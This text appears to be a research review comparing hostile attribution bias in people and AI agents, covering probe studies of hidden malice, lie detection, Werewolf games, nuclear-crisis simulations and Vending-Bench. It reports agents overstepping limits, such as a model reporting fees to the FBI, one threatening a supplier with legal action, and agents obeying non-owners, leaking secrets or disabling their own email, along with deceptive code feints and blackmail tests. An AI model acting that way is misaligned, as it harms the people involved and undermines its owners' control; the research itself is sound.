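From the second round on, the partner defects every time, as the agent's training would lead it to expect. If the agent cooperates once as an experiment, it gets nothing in that round, because the partner is still copying the agent's last defection and doesn't cooperate until the next round. An agent that judges each move by its immediate result will conclude that cooperation fails, while one that considers later rounds can discover that the partner was only responding to it. Dodge describes the same pattern in aggressive children, who provoke the hostility they expect.

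To measure the effect of hostile training, researchers could train one group of agents only against exploiters and an otherwise identical group against a mix of exploiters and cooperators, then pair both groups with friendly partners who sometimes make mistakes. If the first group retaliated more after a mistake, its training would be the cause. Researchers could then let both groups keep learning to see how long the difference lasts. They could also show some agents how the deals they refused would have turned out, to see how much of the difference persists because agents normally see only the outcomes of deals they accept.

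Language models also learn about people from human text, which is a skewed sample of life. People write about betrayals more often than about acquaintances who behaved as expected, and in stories a stranger's odd behaviour usually turns out to mean something. Text also contains people's beliefs about each other. If writers are as cynical as the participants who expected 52% of strangers to be honest when 80% were, a model that reproduced their opinion perfectly would underestimate strangers' honesty. But skewed text need not produce a suspicious model. The model that Wu and Shi tested had learned from human writing, yet it attributed malice to the employee far less often than people did.

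## How current AI systems judge motives and threats

Current language models usually err towards charity when judging why someone acted, though some have inferred hostility that was not there. A model may judge another party hostile because it holds a false belief about them, has a low threshold for acting on a small risk, or is confused about what has happened. The judgement can also be justified caution. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which the model had nothing at stake, and in only a few tests was the harmful act directed at the model itself.

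### Why a doctor reported a colleague

In November 2026, Wu and Shi published the most complete study of how models attribute malice. In their main scenario, the reader works at a clinic where one doctor, Dr Schmitt, bills an insurer for services he never provided. Another doctor, Dr Bauer, finds out and either tells nobody or reports it to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. The reader then rates 12 statements about Dr Bauer's reasons on a scale from 1 to 6. The statements cover four motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest, and a wish to harm, which includes wanting to humiliate people or make them look bad.

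A report harms Dr Schmitt whatever the motive behind it, so the story works like an ambiguous provocation with somebody else as the victim.

Wu and Shi compared ratings from ten models with human ratings from two earlier samples, of 125 and 742 people. One model was Gemma 4 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Four were recent Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1), and five were earlier models from other developers (GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 8B). All ten rated a doctor who reported the fraud as more concerned for others and less malicious than people did.

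| Difference from people's ratings, in points | Concern for others | Self-interest | Wish to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.87 to 1.16 higher | 0.87 to 1.24 lower | 0.47 to 0.97 lower |
| Four Claude models | 0.59 to 1.59 higher | 0.10 to 1.46 lower | 0.08 to 1.71 lower |
| Five earlier models | 0.59 to 2.40 higher | 0.56 to 1.89 lower | 0.69 to 2.35 lower |

The ranges cover different ways of reporting as well as different models. In at least one case, a Claude model's rating of the wish to harm was within 0.08 points of people's, so the gap is not always large. Like people, Gemma rated malice highest when Dr Bauer went to a newspaper. When he kept quiet, Gemma rated him lower than people did on all four motives, including duty and concern for others, so its ratings were not always more favourable than people's.

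### Missing malice or hidden malice

The model may give a low rating because it infers little malice in Dr Bauer, or it may infer some and not report it, perhaps because post-training taught it not to accuse a whistleblower of spite. The difference matters for agents because an unreported inference could still affect a model's actions.

Wu and Shi looked for hidden malice in Gemma with linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier that learns which direction in a model's activations corresponds to a property, here a motive. To train the probes, Wu and Shi wrote short texts about 70 everyday events, many of which involved telling someone, such as a coach or landlord, about a problem. Each event came in four versions that differed only in the sentence stating the person's motive, so a probe could not succeed by recognising the event. Three volunteers read the texts and picked the intended motive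 in 98% of their judgements.

The researchers then recorded two values just before Gemma answered, the probe's reading of the activations and the rating Gemma was going to give. They put both on one scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposite motive. If Gemma were hiding malice, the probe's reading would be well above the rating.

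| Probe's reading / Gemma's rating | Wish to harm | Duty | Concern for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to the compliance office | 0.10 / −0.02 | 0.69 / 1.18 | 0.05 / 0.79 |
| Reported to the authorities | 0.16 / 0.01 | 0.66 / 1.26 | 0.08 / 0.75 |
| Reported to a newspaper | 0.53 / 0.46 | 0.42 / 1.05 | 0.27 / 0.50 |

For the wish to harm, the probe readings were slightly higher than Gemma's ratings, but the gaps were within the margin of error in the two comparisons that Wu and Shi had preregistered (the compliance office and the authorities). Gemma may still have suppressed its judgement of malice a little. For duty and concern for others, its ratings of Dr Bauer were far above the probe readings. A model's favourable statements about someone may therefore be a worse guide to its internal judgement than its silence about malice.

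Wu and Shi checked that the probe could detect malice, because a probe that could not would also give low readings. When the story stated that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, the reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. When the story only gave Dr Bauer a reason for resentment, the reading rose by 0.24 and Gemma's rating of his wish to harm rose by 0.20. Steering Gemma towards malice raised its ratings of the wish to harm to the level of human ratings, which suggests the ratings depend on this part of the activations. Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma represents malice weakly in this story and does not suppress it at the output.

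The same gap appeared when the question didn't ask about malice. Gemma had to complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to", where Stephan was an employee who had learned of his colleagues' misconduct. At most 1% of its answers named a wish to harm the colleagues, compared with 8.5 to 16.3% of people's.

When the story mentioned that Stephan had a grudge against his colleagues, Gemma named a hostile motive in 55 to 93% of its answers. An equally long sentence about Stephan moving an armchair left the figure at 0 to 7%, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. Gemma seems to treat malice as very unlikely by default but to give great weight to any reason for it. It may give too much weight, because in stories a grudge rarely comes up unless it matters. Nobody showed the grudge sentence to people, so it is unclear whether they would have reacted as strongly.

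### What the whistleblower stories leave open

These results are evidence against language models having a general tendency to see malice, but they don't show that the models judge malice correctly. Dr Bauer is fictional, so there is no true motive to check their answers against. If real whistleblowers want to hurt someone about a tenth of the time, the models are too charitable, and if whistleblowers almost never want to, people are too suspicious. Each prompt also asked the model to answer as a person of a certain age and gender, to match the human samples, so some of the charitable answers may reflect the model's prediction of what such a person would say.

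The models also had nothing at stake, unlike the threatened boys in Dodge and Somberg's experiment. Both stories are about whistleblowing, which many people admire, so a model may judge a whistleblower more favorably than a contractor who misses a deadline or a stranger who asks for a password.

Wu and Shi could examine the internals of only one of the ten models, Gemma, so the other nine may represent more malice that doesn't appear in their answers than Gemma does. A linear probe can also miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly.

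Running the same test on Gemma before post-training did not show whether the charity comes from post-training, because that version hardly used the rating scale. Its ratings of texts that stated a motive and texts that stated the opposite differed by about half a point, compared with 2.3 to 2.7 points after post-training. The probe found no more malice in the earlier version, which is weak evidence that post-training did not remove any. It is still unclear whether a model learns this charity from human writing or from its developers, and therefore whether a differently trained agent would share it.

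### Liars and honest people

Models could judge whistleblowers charitably and still readily classify people as liars. Lie detection is also easier to score than motive attribution, because researchers often know who was lying.

Early results again showed that models were too trusting. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2023) collected nearly 1,000 judgements from people and language models. People judged 59 to 64% of the messages truthful, compared with 67 to 99% for the models. GPT-4 showed no suspicion of deception unless someone asked it to assess honesty. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) reports that models that reason before answering judge fewer statements true than other models do, but still more than people do. Several advanced models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, recognised true statements well but lies poorly.

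The main result in the other direction comes from Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, judge recordings of people in 12 studies. In some recordings, interviewers asked people whether they had cheated. According to the preprint, the model judged that more than three-quarters of these interviewees had cheated and were lying about it.

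*Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one study, the model correctly judged 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. It therefore called 80.5% of the honest people liars, nearly the same share as of the real liars. If half the interviewees were lying, a person the model called a liar would have a 52% chance of being one, so its verdict was almost useless. With a realistic share of liars, accuracy fell to 15.9%, presumably because most people were honest and the model called most honest people liars.

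This looks more like a false belief than a low threshold for calling someone a liar. Higley and the two abstracts mention no penalty for missing a liar, so the model had no evident reason to accept so many false alarms. It was also more trusting in a different setting, judging 71.7% of people truthful when they talked about their feelings towards friends. The model seems to have treated the interrogation itself as evidence of guilt, perhaps because in crime stories the person who denies everything is often guilty. But it gave verdicts rather than probabilities, so a low threshold that applied only to interrogations would also fit the results.

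The wording of the question can also make a model more likely to judge a text deceptive. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) describes tests in which small models labelled most texts as truthful when asked a simple question, but labelled more of them as deceptive when asked to reason step by step. The shift was especially marked in Mistral-7B. The texts and the stakes stayed the same, so justified caution cannot explain the change. A request to examine a text closely may suggest that something is wrong with it. Larger models, including GPT-4o, still mostly chose "truthful" whatever the prompt.

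These biases are so easy to shift partly because a person's words reveal little about whether they are lying. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 3,653 automated lie detectors. Average accuracy was 74.4% when half the statements were lies, and language models did no better than older methods. With such weak evidence, the prior expectation of how likely a lie is should decide many cases.

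The detectors also made poor use of base rates. When one class made up 90% of the statements, their average accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% they would have achieved by always guessing the more common class. If 90 out of 100 statements are honest, a detector with that accuracy makes about 16 errors. Only ten of the statements are lies, so at least six of the errors must be false accusations. A company that screened mostly honest customers with such a system would get many false alarms, even if the system showed no bias towards suspicion when lies and truths were equally common.

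### Suspicion that comes from an accuser

An agent can also pick up a false suspicion from someone else. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* with Werewolf, the game of hidden enemies that Smolin and Wilder also used. Language models played 200 games and produced 1,224 messages in which one player voiced suspicion of another or accused them. The researchers then gave 40 open models the role of a player on the villagers' side. Each model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly on the villagers' side) to +3 (strongly on the wolves' side), then read the message and reported how far its view of each had moved.

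An outright accusation moved the models' view of the accused towards "wolf" by an average of 0.98 points when the accuser was a villager and 0.74 when he was a wolf. In both cases, the models then saw the accuser as more innocent. A wolf could therefore cast suspicion on an honest player and improve his own reputation with one message.

Yang and colleagues see this as uncritical trust, which is only partly fair because players cannot see who the wolves are, and it may be reasonable to believe an accuser who has seemed honest so far. Believing an accuser whom the model already took for a wolf is a clearer error. When such an accuser really was a wolf, models with up to 4 billion parameters still moved 0.30 points towards believing him. Models with 30 billion or more moved 0.12 points the other way, which makes sense if wolves tend to accuse villagers.

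The smaller models held a false belief about the accused. Stakes did not contribute to this error, because the models only reported what they believed. The error made them too trusting of one player and too suspicious of another, so it is not a general readiness to see enemies. The 40 models did not include the leading closed models, which may do better if the trend with size continues.

### Accidents in simulated nuclear crises

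The models in Yang's study were observers, but in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) the hostile acts were aimed at the models themselves. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, and chose its own from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models did not see these values.

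Gemini's forecasts were on average 55 points more aggressive than its opponents' actions. GPT-5.2's were 43 points too mild, and Claude's were only 6 points too aggressive. Only Gemini, then, clearly tended to overestimate the threat. This is a bias in threat inference rather than intent attribution, because the models forecast what their opponents would do, not why.

The average error may also come from a few large errors. Gemini made about 180 forecasts, and 20 that were each 500 points too high would account for the whole average. Gemini also did not consistently overestimate threats. Payne found that it twice dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as bluffs and lost when GPT-5.2 escalated.

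The games also included accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, where the lowest step was a public hint about nuclear weapons, the software had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only that model was informed of the change. Its opponent saw a sudden escalation that could have been deliberate, which made the accident an ambiguous provocation. Accidents happened on 46 turns, and no model told its opponent that the escalation was unintended.

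Payne concludes that the models mistook each other's accidents for deliberate aggression. He compares this to the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to explain others' behaviour by their character when circumstances caused it. He supports the conclusion with two quotations and does not say how often the models made this mistake.

The quotations are also weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because both are about Claude. After one of Claude's accidents, Gemini noted that Claude had exceeded its stated intentions in four of the last five turns and took this as proof that Claude was willing to shatter international norms. If each turn had at most a 15% chance of an accident, accidents alone would produce such a run less than once in 400 times. Gemini was therefore right to see a deliberate pattern, even if it misread the latest escalation.

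Claude did more than it had announced in 70% of its actions in the middle of the scale. Accidents can explain only about a fifth of those surprises, so an opponent who assumed that each one was deliberate would usually have been right. GPT-5.2 exceeded its announcements only 9.9% of the time, so a surprise from it was much more likely to be an accident. Payne does not report whether the models gave GPT-5.2 more benefit of the doubt than they gave Claude, which would be a better test of their judgement.

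GPT-5.2 sometimes made the opposite mistake. It attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had announced to poor self-control, but Payne considers the habit a deliberate strategy. A player with hostile attribution bias would have been unlikely to blame poor self-control.

The briefings encouraged suspicion too. One side read that its opponent was erratic and had a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. In one scenario, each side read that the other was preparing a nuclear strike and that whoever hesitated would face annihilation. In one game of that scenario, Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn, after GPT-5.2 had issued final warnings three turns in a row. In another, Claude pointed out significant gaps in the intelligence it had received, and began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions.

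A model that trusts such a briefing may hold a false belief, but that does not make the belief biased. Because the game rewards striking first, even a model with accurate beliefs would have a lower threshold for attacking. Most of the suspicion that Payne quotes therefore looks like justified caution under the rules of the game. The best evidence of a false belief is the average of Gemini's forecasts.

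### A vending machine and the FBI

Two older cases look more like plain misreadings of other people. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested language models by having them run a simulated vending machine for months of simulated time. The models ordered goods from suppliers by email, stocked the machine, set prices and paid a fee of $2 a day.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock the vending machine with goods that had not arrived yet. When that failed, it wrongly concluded that the business was about to collapse and announced that it had shut the business down. The simulation kept charging the daily fee, which the model reported to the FBI as an "automated cyber financial crime".

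This is mainly confusion about the situation. An unexplained charge to a closed business's account would have been suspicious, so the accusation followed fairly sensibly from the false premise that the business had closed. The model did not single out anyone or misjudge their intentions.

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It had checked for the goods only once, before they arrived. It wrote to the supplier every day, called his response deliberately evasive, and shortened its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second. A late delivery was an obvious harmless explanation. The belief survived through a kind of selective feedback, because the model never made the second inventory check that would have disproved it.

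Haiku was therefore confused about a delivery and also held a false belief about a person. Other models were often confused in the same way but were rarely hostile. Gemini 1.5 Pro and o3-mini also assumed that their orders had already arrived. Gemini concluded that it was nearly out of money and gave up, while o3-mini looked for someone who could fix the problem and later stopped using its tools correctly. Backlund and Petersson ran each model only five times in the standard version and did not count accusations, so we cannot tell from the test how often models blamed others.

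All these models are now out of date. A later version of the test, Vending-Bench 2, includes suppliers who try to exploit the agent, so some suspicion is justified. Researchers counting accusations would have to separate the justified ones from the rest.

More recent agents in a realistic setting have shown the opposite weakness. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, long-term memory and control of their own virtual computers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes agents that obeyed people other than their owners, gave away sensitive information and could be fooled by false identities. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret for someone who was not its owner.

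These errors are missed threats. But the researchers were looking for security failures, and wrongly refusing an honest request would not have caused one. Shapira and colleagues also report selected cases and no failure rates. The study therefore shows that agents can be far too trusting, without establishing that they are rarely too suspicious.

### The missing experiment

No study described so far shows whether AI agents read hostile intent into ambiguous acts against themselves. Wu and Shi measured beliefs about motives, but the model was a bystander. Payne's models were the targets of real provocations, but he did not ask them how likely each one was to be deliberate. An experiment to test this would direct ambiguous acts at a model and ask it how likely each was to be deliberate, with a known correct answer.

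Suppose a colleague deletes a file that an agent needs for a report. The agent has the base rates for such deletions, which are 10% sabotage and 90% accidents. The log shows that the colleague opened the file just before deleting it, which happens in 60% of sabotage cases and 20% of accidents. Out of 1,000 deletions, 60 sabotage cases and 180 accidents would fit this pattern, so the correct probability of sabotage is 60/240, or 25%.

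The agent can ask the colleague to restore the file or report him to security. If overlooking sabotage is as bad as making a false accusation, the agent should report him only when the probability of sabotage is above 50%. If overlooking sabotage is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. An agent whose estimate is between 10% and 50% should therefore ask in the first case and report in the second. The experimenters would vary the stakes, keep the evidence the same, and ask the agent for its probability of sabotage in a separate conversation.

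| Agent | Stated probability of sabotage | Reports when errors are equally bad | Reports when a miss is nine times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified caution | 25% | No | Yes |
| Threshold too low | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| False belief | For example, 60% | Yes | Yes |

The experimenters also need to check separately whether the agent is confused about the facts. Before asking about motives, they could ask which file is missing, who deleted it and whether a backup exists. Claude 3.5 Haiku would have failed a question about whether its goods had arrived. The set should also include some clearly accidental deletions and some clearly deliberate ones, to confirm that the agent can tell them apart.

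The next test would vary the victim. The log would be identical in every trial, but the file would belong to the agent in half of them and to another agent, whose work it was only reviewing, in the rest. If the agent gave a probability of 25% as a reviewer and 45% as the victim, something about being the target would be distorting its belief, whether or not the cause resembled wounded pride or anger.

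Past harm can also raise an agent's estimate of sabotage, sometimes correctly. If a colleague has sabotaged the agent before, he is more likely to be doing it again, so a higher estimate would be right. A better test for bias is a case where someone unconnected with the colleague harmed the agent, and the agent still has good reason to believe that the rate of sabotage is 10%. A higher estimate there would match what Liu and colleagues found in insulted students.

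The software would randomly determine whether each deletion was sabotage. The experimenters would then know which accusations were false, and could check whether a quarter of the suspicious-looking deletions were deliberate, as the agent's estimates should imply. A mundane setting would help, because a model might treat a dramatic sabotage scenario as fiction, as Anthropic suspects happened in its blackmail tests.

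Two searches of recent preprints found no one who had run this experiment, although a fuller search might. Several studies come close. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (2025) uses language models to score people's answers to a standard test of hostile attribution, but doesn't have the models take the test. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) describes a way to test how well language-model agents infer the hidden intentions behind others' actions. This measures skill, and an agent could be bad at inferring intentions without leaning towards suspicion.

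In *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, Myers and Gao (2025) gave models ten everyday conflicts from a questionnaire about provocation. When the models chose from a list of ten responses, they always picked the most passive. Myers and Gao then calculated the probability that five models assigned to various prewritten responses, and a violent response was the most probable in 13 to 77% of cases, depending on the model. They interpret this as a hidden preference for violence, but the probability of a sentence also depends on its wording. The study also measured how models would respond to a provocation, and a model can favour a violent response without attributing hostile intent to the other person.

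Existing data may offer the quickest partial answer. Payne has put the full results of his games online, including what each model wrote about its opponent on every turn. Someone could compare the models' comments after the 46 accidental escalations with their comments after deliberate ones of the same size by the same opponent. The two sets should be much alike, because the models could not see which of their opponents' escalations were accidental. The useful measure would be how often the models mentioned that an escalation might have been an accident, and whether they did so more often with opponents who usually kept their word.

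## Differences in memory, copying, inspection and correction

Suppose the deleted-file experiment found that an agent overestimates sabotage when the file is its own. Whether the agent has the same bias as the aggressive boys Dodge studied depends on what "the same" means.

### Behaviour, computation and physical cause

Two agents share a behaviour if they make the same choices in the same situations. They share a computation if they also reach those choices by the same steps, such as starting from an inflated prior and revising it too slowly. They share a physical cause if the same kind of physical system carries out those steps, such as a brain in a body with a racing heart. The three buying agents that refused the same sellers shared a behaviour but not a computation. If a person learned to expect hostility by the equations of the hierarchical Gaussian filter, a program that followed the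 same equations would share the person's computation but not its physical cause.

Matching behaviour in people and language models is weak evidence that the same computation produced it. Wu and Shi point out that a model can reach the same verdict as a person without inferring the same motive. In their earlier work, five models ranked versions of the story by the whistleblower's moral character in the same order as people did, but attributed kinder motives to him than people did.

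While conditions stay the same, an agent's past behaviour is enough to predict what it will do. A company can estimate how many honest sellers its agent will refuse next month from how many it refused last month. Once conditions change, the prediction depends on how the agent reaches its decisions. For instance, if insurance made a fraud no worse than a lost sale, an agent that refused sellers because fraud was costly would refuse fewer of them, but an agent that overestimated how common fraud is would not.

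A diagnosis identifies the belief or threshold at fault in the computation. The remedy also depends on the physical cause, which determines how that belief or threshold can be changed. Ten minutes alone may calm an angry boy but has no effect on a classifier. Someone who overestimates how often others are hostile may need months among kinder people, whereas a developer can retrain a model that makes the same error or try stating the true rate of hostility in its instructions.

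The argument that AI agents lack the causes of human hostile attribution is mainly about physical causes, such as a racing heart. It gives a good reason to doubt that anger-management techniques would work on AI agents, but a weaker reason to expect the agents to judge people fairly. If a buyer wrongly suspects an honest seller, the seller loses the sale whether or not the buyer is physically agitated.

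### Grudges and written records

Human anger usually fades within hours or days. Verduyn and Lavrijsen (2014), in *Which emotions last longest and why*, asked 233 high-school students how long recent emotions had lasted. Half the students counted an emotion as over when they first stopped feeling it, and their median for anger was 24 hours. The other half counted it as over only when they had fully recovered. That should have taken longer, but their median was two hours. Each figure comes from only about 36 episodes, so neither is precise. Emotions tended to last longer when they concerned important events and when people brooded on them.

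A grudge can outlast the anger that started it. In *Holding Grudges*, Van Monsjou concluded from interviews that a grudge gradually becomes dormant but that a reminder can restore it to nearly its original strength. She counts a changed expectation of the future as one component of a grudge. An agent with no feelings could have that component, because an expectation is a belief.

How long an AI agent's suspicion lasts depends on the memory its developers give it. An agent that forgets everything between sessions cannot hold a grudge, but it also cannot remember that a colleague it suspected turned out to be innocent, so a false prior from training will return in each new session. An agent that keeps written notes can learn from such cases, but its notes do not fade, and they may preserve an accusation without the doubts that went with it. The note "He sabotaged my report" gives the agent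 much less information for reconsidering its suspicion later than "he deleted my file, and I don't know why".

Notes can also lead an agent to count the same evidence twice. In the example of the deleted file, the log entry was three times as likely after sabotage as after an accident, which raised the correct estimate of the probability of sabotage from 10% to 25%. If the agent writes down 25%, then reads the log again the next day and treats it as new evidence, its estimate rises to 50%. A third reading raises it to 75%, although the agent has learned nothing new since the first. People who brood on an insult may do something similar.

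A longer record can reduce cooperation even when it is accurate. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds they could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 47% of the time when it could see no past rounds, 92% when it could see two, and 21% when it could see 80.

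The record's content mattered more than its length. In one game, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. The experiment was useful, but falsifying an agent's record would be a dangerous remedy because the agent would also trust a partner who had really cheated it. In another test, a copy of a model that could see 80 rounds played the trust game against a copy that could see two. With Llama 4 Scout, the copy with the longer memory cooperated 28 percentage points less than its partner, although both had been through the same rounds.

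It is unclear whether any of this was hostile attribution. As the history grew, cooperative words such as "trust" became rarer in the models' written reasoning, while defensive words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as common. This seems to reflect less planning for mutual benefit more than greater suspicion of partners, though word counts are a crude measure of both. People may be vulnerable to the same effect. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, found that people also cooperated most when their memory was limited.

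An AI agent's permanent notes make harmful misreading more likely if they record accusations without the doubts, but less likely if they also include the evidence that later cleared someone, which an angry person may well forget.

### Copies that share a mistake

If one shopkeeper mistakes a customer for a thief, the customer can go to another shop. Going elsewhere helps less if every shop uses the same model. Suppose an agent mistakes an honest seller for a fraud 20% of the time. If ten companies used copies of that agent that responded identically, the chance that all ten would refuse the same honest seller would be 20%, compared with about one in ten million if their agents' errors were independent.

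Voting among copies fails for the same reason. A majority of nine independent agents would wrongly condemn the seller only about 2% of the time. Nine identical copies would do so 20% of the time, and their agreement would misleadingly look like strong confirmation.

Different models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second set of questions with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. Some of the agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are tempting to people too.

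Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, about 20% got none. If every firm had used the same model for the same job, the figure would have been 75%. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but the simulation shows how, if one model underrates an applicant, others may too.

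Asking another copy of the same agent to review an accusation is unlikely to help much. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it overrated less accurate models because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes. A reviewer that shares the accuser's false belief about what harmless people do would likewise tend to approve a false accusation.

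Copying a model makes a misreading harder to detect and more harmful, since the person misread has fewer alternatives to turn to. It does not make any single misreading more likely. People in one culture also share prejudices, but no two people are as alike as two copies of a model.

### Programs that read each other's code

Agents may sometimes be able to settle doubts about intent by inspection, which people cannot do. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, as before, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

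In another version of the game, each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it get 3 points each. A player who switches to a program that always defects gets only 1, because the code no longer matches. Neither player can gain by switching, so cooperation is stable even though they meet only once. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the idea goes back to the 1980s.

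This program is prone to false alarms. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the first copy does.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) offers a better program, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. The system can prove this conditional for the statement "both programs cooperate", because if that statement is provable, both programs will find the proof and cooperate. The statement is therefore provable, and both programs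 cooperate.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that searches only for proofs up to a set length and defects if it finds none. No opponent can exploit it, but it still defects against harmless programs that are too complicated for it to analyse.

Language models can already read simple strategies. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 programs and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly about 88% of the time. People had written these strategies as ordinary code, but a language-model agent's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no one can read in the same way. Duclaux and colleagues note that in most practical settings an agent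 has only partial access to another. It may be able to question the other agent, or may know only which model family it belongs to.

Logs are easier to read than neural networks, but they often leave out the reasons for an action. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which a user's stored preference conflicted with the instructions for a task. The model resolved the conflict by using a tool in 887 runs, and it wrote no explanation in 98.8% of them. A colleague reading the log would see what the agent had done but not why, as with the deleted file.

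Agents also have to keep some information private. In *Trilemma* (2026), 41 of 135 agents revealed a private preference about a colleague despite instructions not to disclose personal information, usually to explain why they could not accept an assignment. An agent that followed the instructions would have had to withhold this harmless explanation and might have seemed uncooperative. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a related difficulty in markets, where a buyer wants to check information before paying for it but obtains it by checking.

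*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) discusses a possible solution to this called structured transparency, which lets someone use information for one narrow purpose while it otherwise stays private. For example, a program that both sides trust could read an agent's instructions and report only whether they included an order to delete the file. This would reveal a hostile order, but not a hostile habit the agent had learned in training.

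Inspection makes misreading less likely when agents can use it. It helps most between agents that companies have designed to be open with each other, and least with a stranger's agent, whose intent is likely to be most in doubt.

### The cost of trusting everyone

An agent that suspected nobody would never raise a false alarm, but it would be easy to cheat and would attract fraudsters. Suppose fraudsters heard about a trusting version of the high-stakes agent and their share of the market rose from 2% to 5%. For every 1,000 sellers, the agent's losses would rise from the equivalent of turning away 400 honest sellers to the equivalent of turning away 1,000, which is worse than refusing everyone.

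Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured exploitation in a contest between programs written by language models. Each model could revise its program after seeing its opponent's previous code. The researchers told some models to use deception where it helped. Only these models wrote many feints, meaning code that seemed mainly designed to mislead its reader. They only moderately exploited models that were told to play honestly. The honest models often added defences to their programs, which may have limited their losses.

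Someone trying to deceive a human buyer gets only a few attempts before the buyer becomes wary, but an attacker who can run a copy of an AI buyer's model can test thousands of excuses in private, then use the best one on every agent built on that model. If agents were taught to treat an apology as a sign of an accident, attackers would learn to apologise.

Deception makes an agent more likely to miss threats and justifies more suspicion. Developers' response to deception, rather than deception itself, can lead the agent to misjudge harmless people. For example, they might train it on many more attacks without adding harmless cases that look similar.

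### Retraining people and altering models

Interpretation training gives people practice in reading others less suspiciously. In a 2024 review by AlMoghrabi and colleagues, covering 16 randomised studies with 1,449 participants, it reduced hostile interpretations by 0.62 standard deviations, but the effect was significant only on tests that resembled the training. Aggression fell significantly only by people's own reports. In an earlier experiment, *CBM-I Training and Its Effect on Interpretations of Intent* (AlMoghrabi, Franken and colleagues, 2021), 40 students were trained to attribute kinder intentions. They did so more than a control group, but the training did not carry over to the other outcomes.

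Another team pooled similar trials and concluded that interpretation training does reduce aggression. *One research question, two meta-analyses, three conclusions* (2024), a reply from AlMoghrabi's team, attributes the disagreement partly to different definitions of the training and of aggression. It concludes that the training changes interpretations but is not an effective treatment for aggression on its own. Other treatments may do better. *Rumination Mediates the Relation of Hostile Attribution to Psychological Maladjustment* cites four studies in which treatments reduced both hostile attribution and aggression, and one exception.

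Developers can alter a model more directly, most simply by changing its decision threshold. If the high-stakes buying agent's threshold rose from 4.8% to 10%, it would deal with the sellers who want advance payment. Per 1,000 sellers, it would deal with 196 more honest ones and suffer 18 more frauds. Its beliefs would stay the same, so this is the right remedy only if the threshold was wrong.

Changing the training data can have much wider effects. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a game in which players contribute to a shared pot, one of four games they studied. In tests with 80 rounds of history visible, the training raised the model's cooperation rate from 50% to almost 100% in that game. It also raised cooperation in the other three, for instance from 35% to 100% in the trust game. The effects of interpretation training in people have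 not spread this far. But the model may simply have learned to cooperate, since 98% of the examples ended in cooperation. It was also playing against copies of itself, so it would have scored just as well even if it could no longer protect itself from a cheat.

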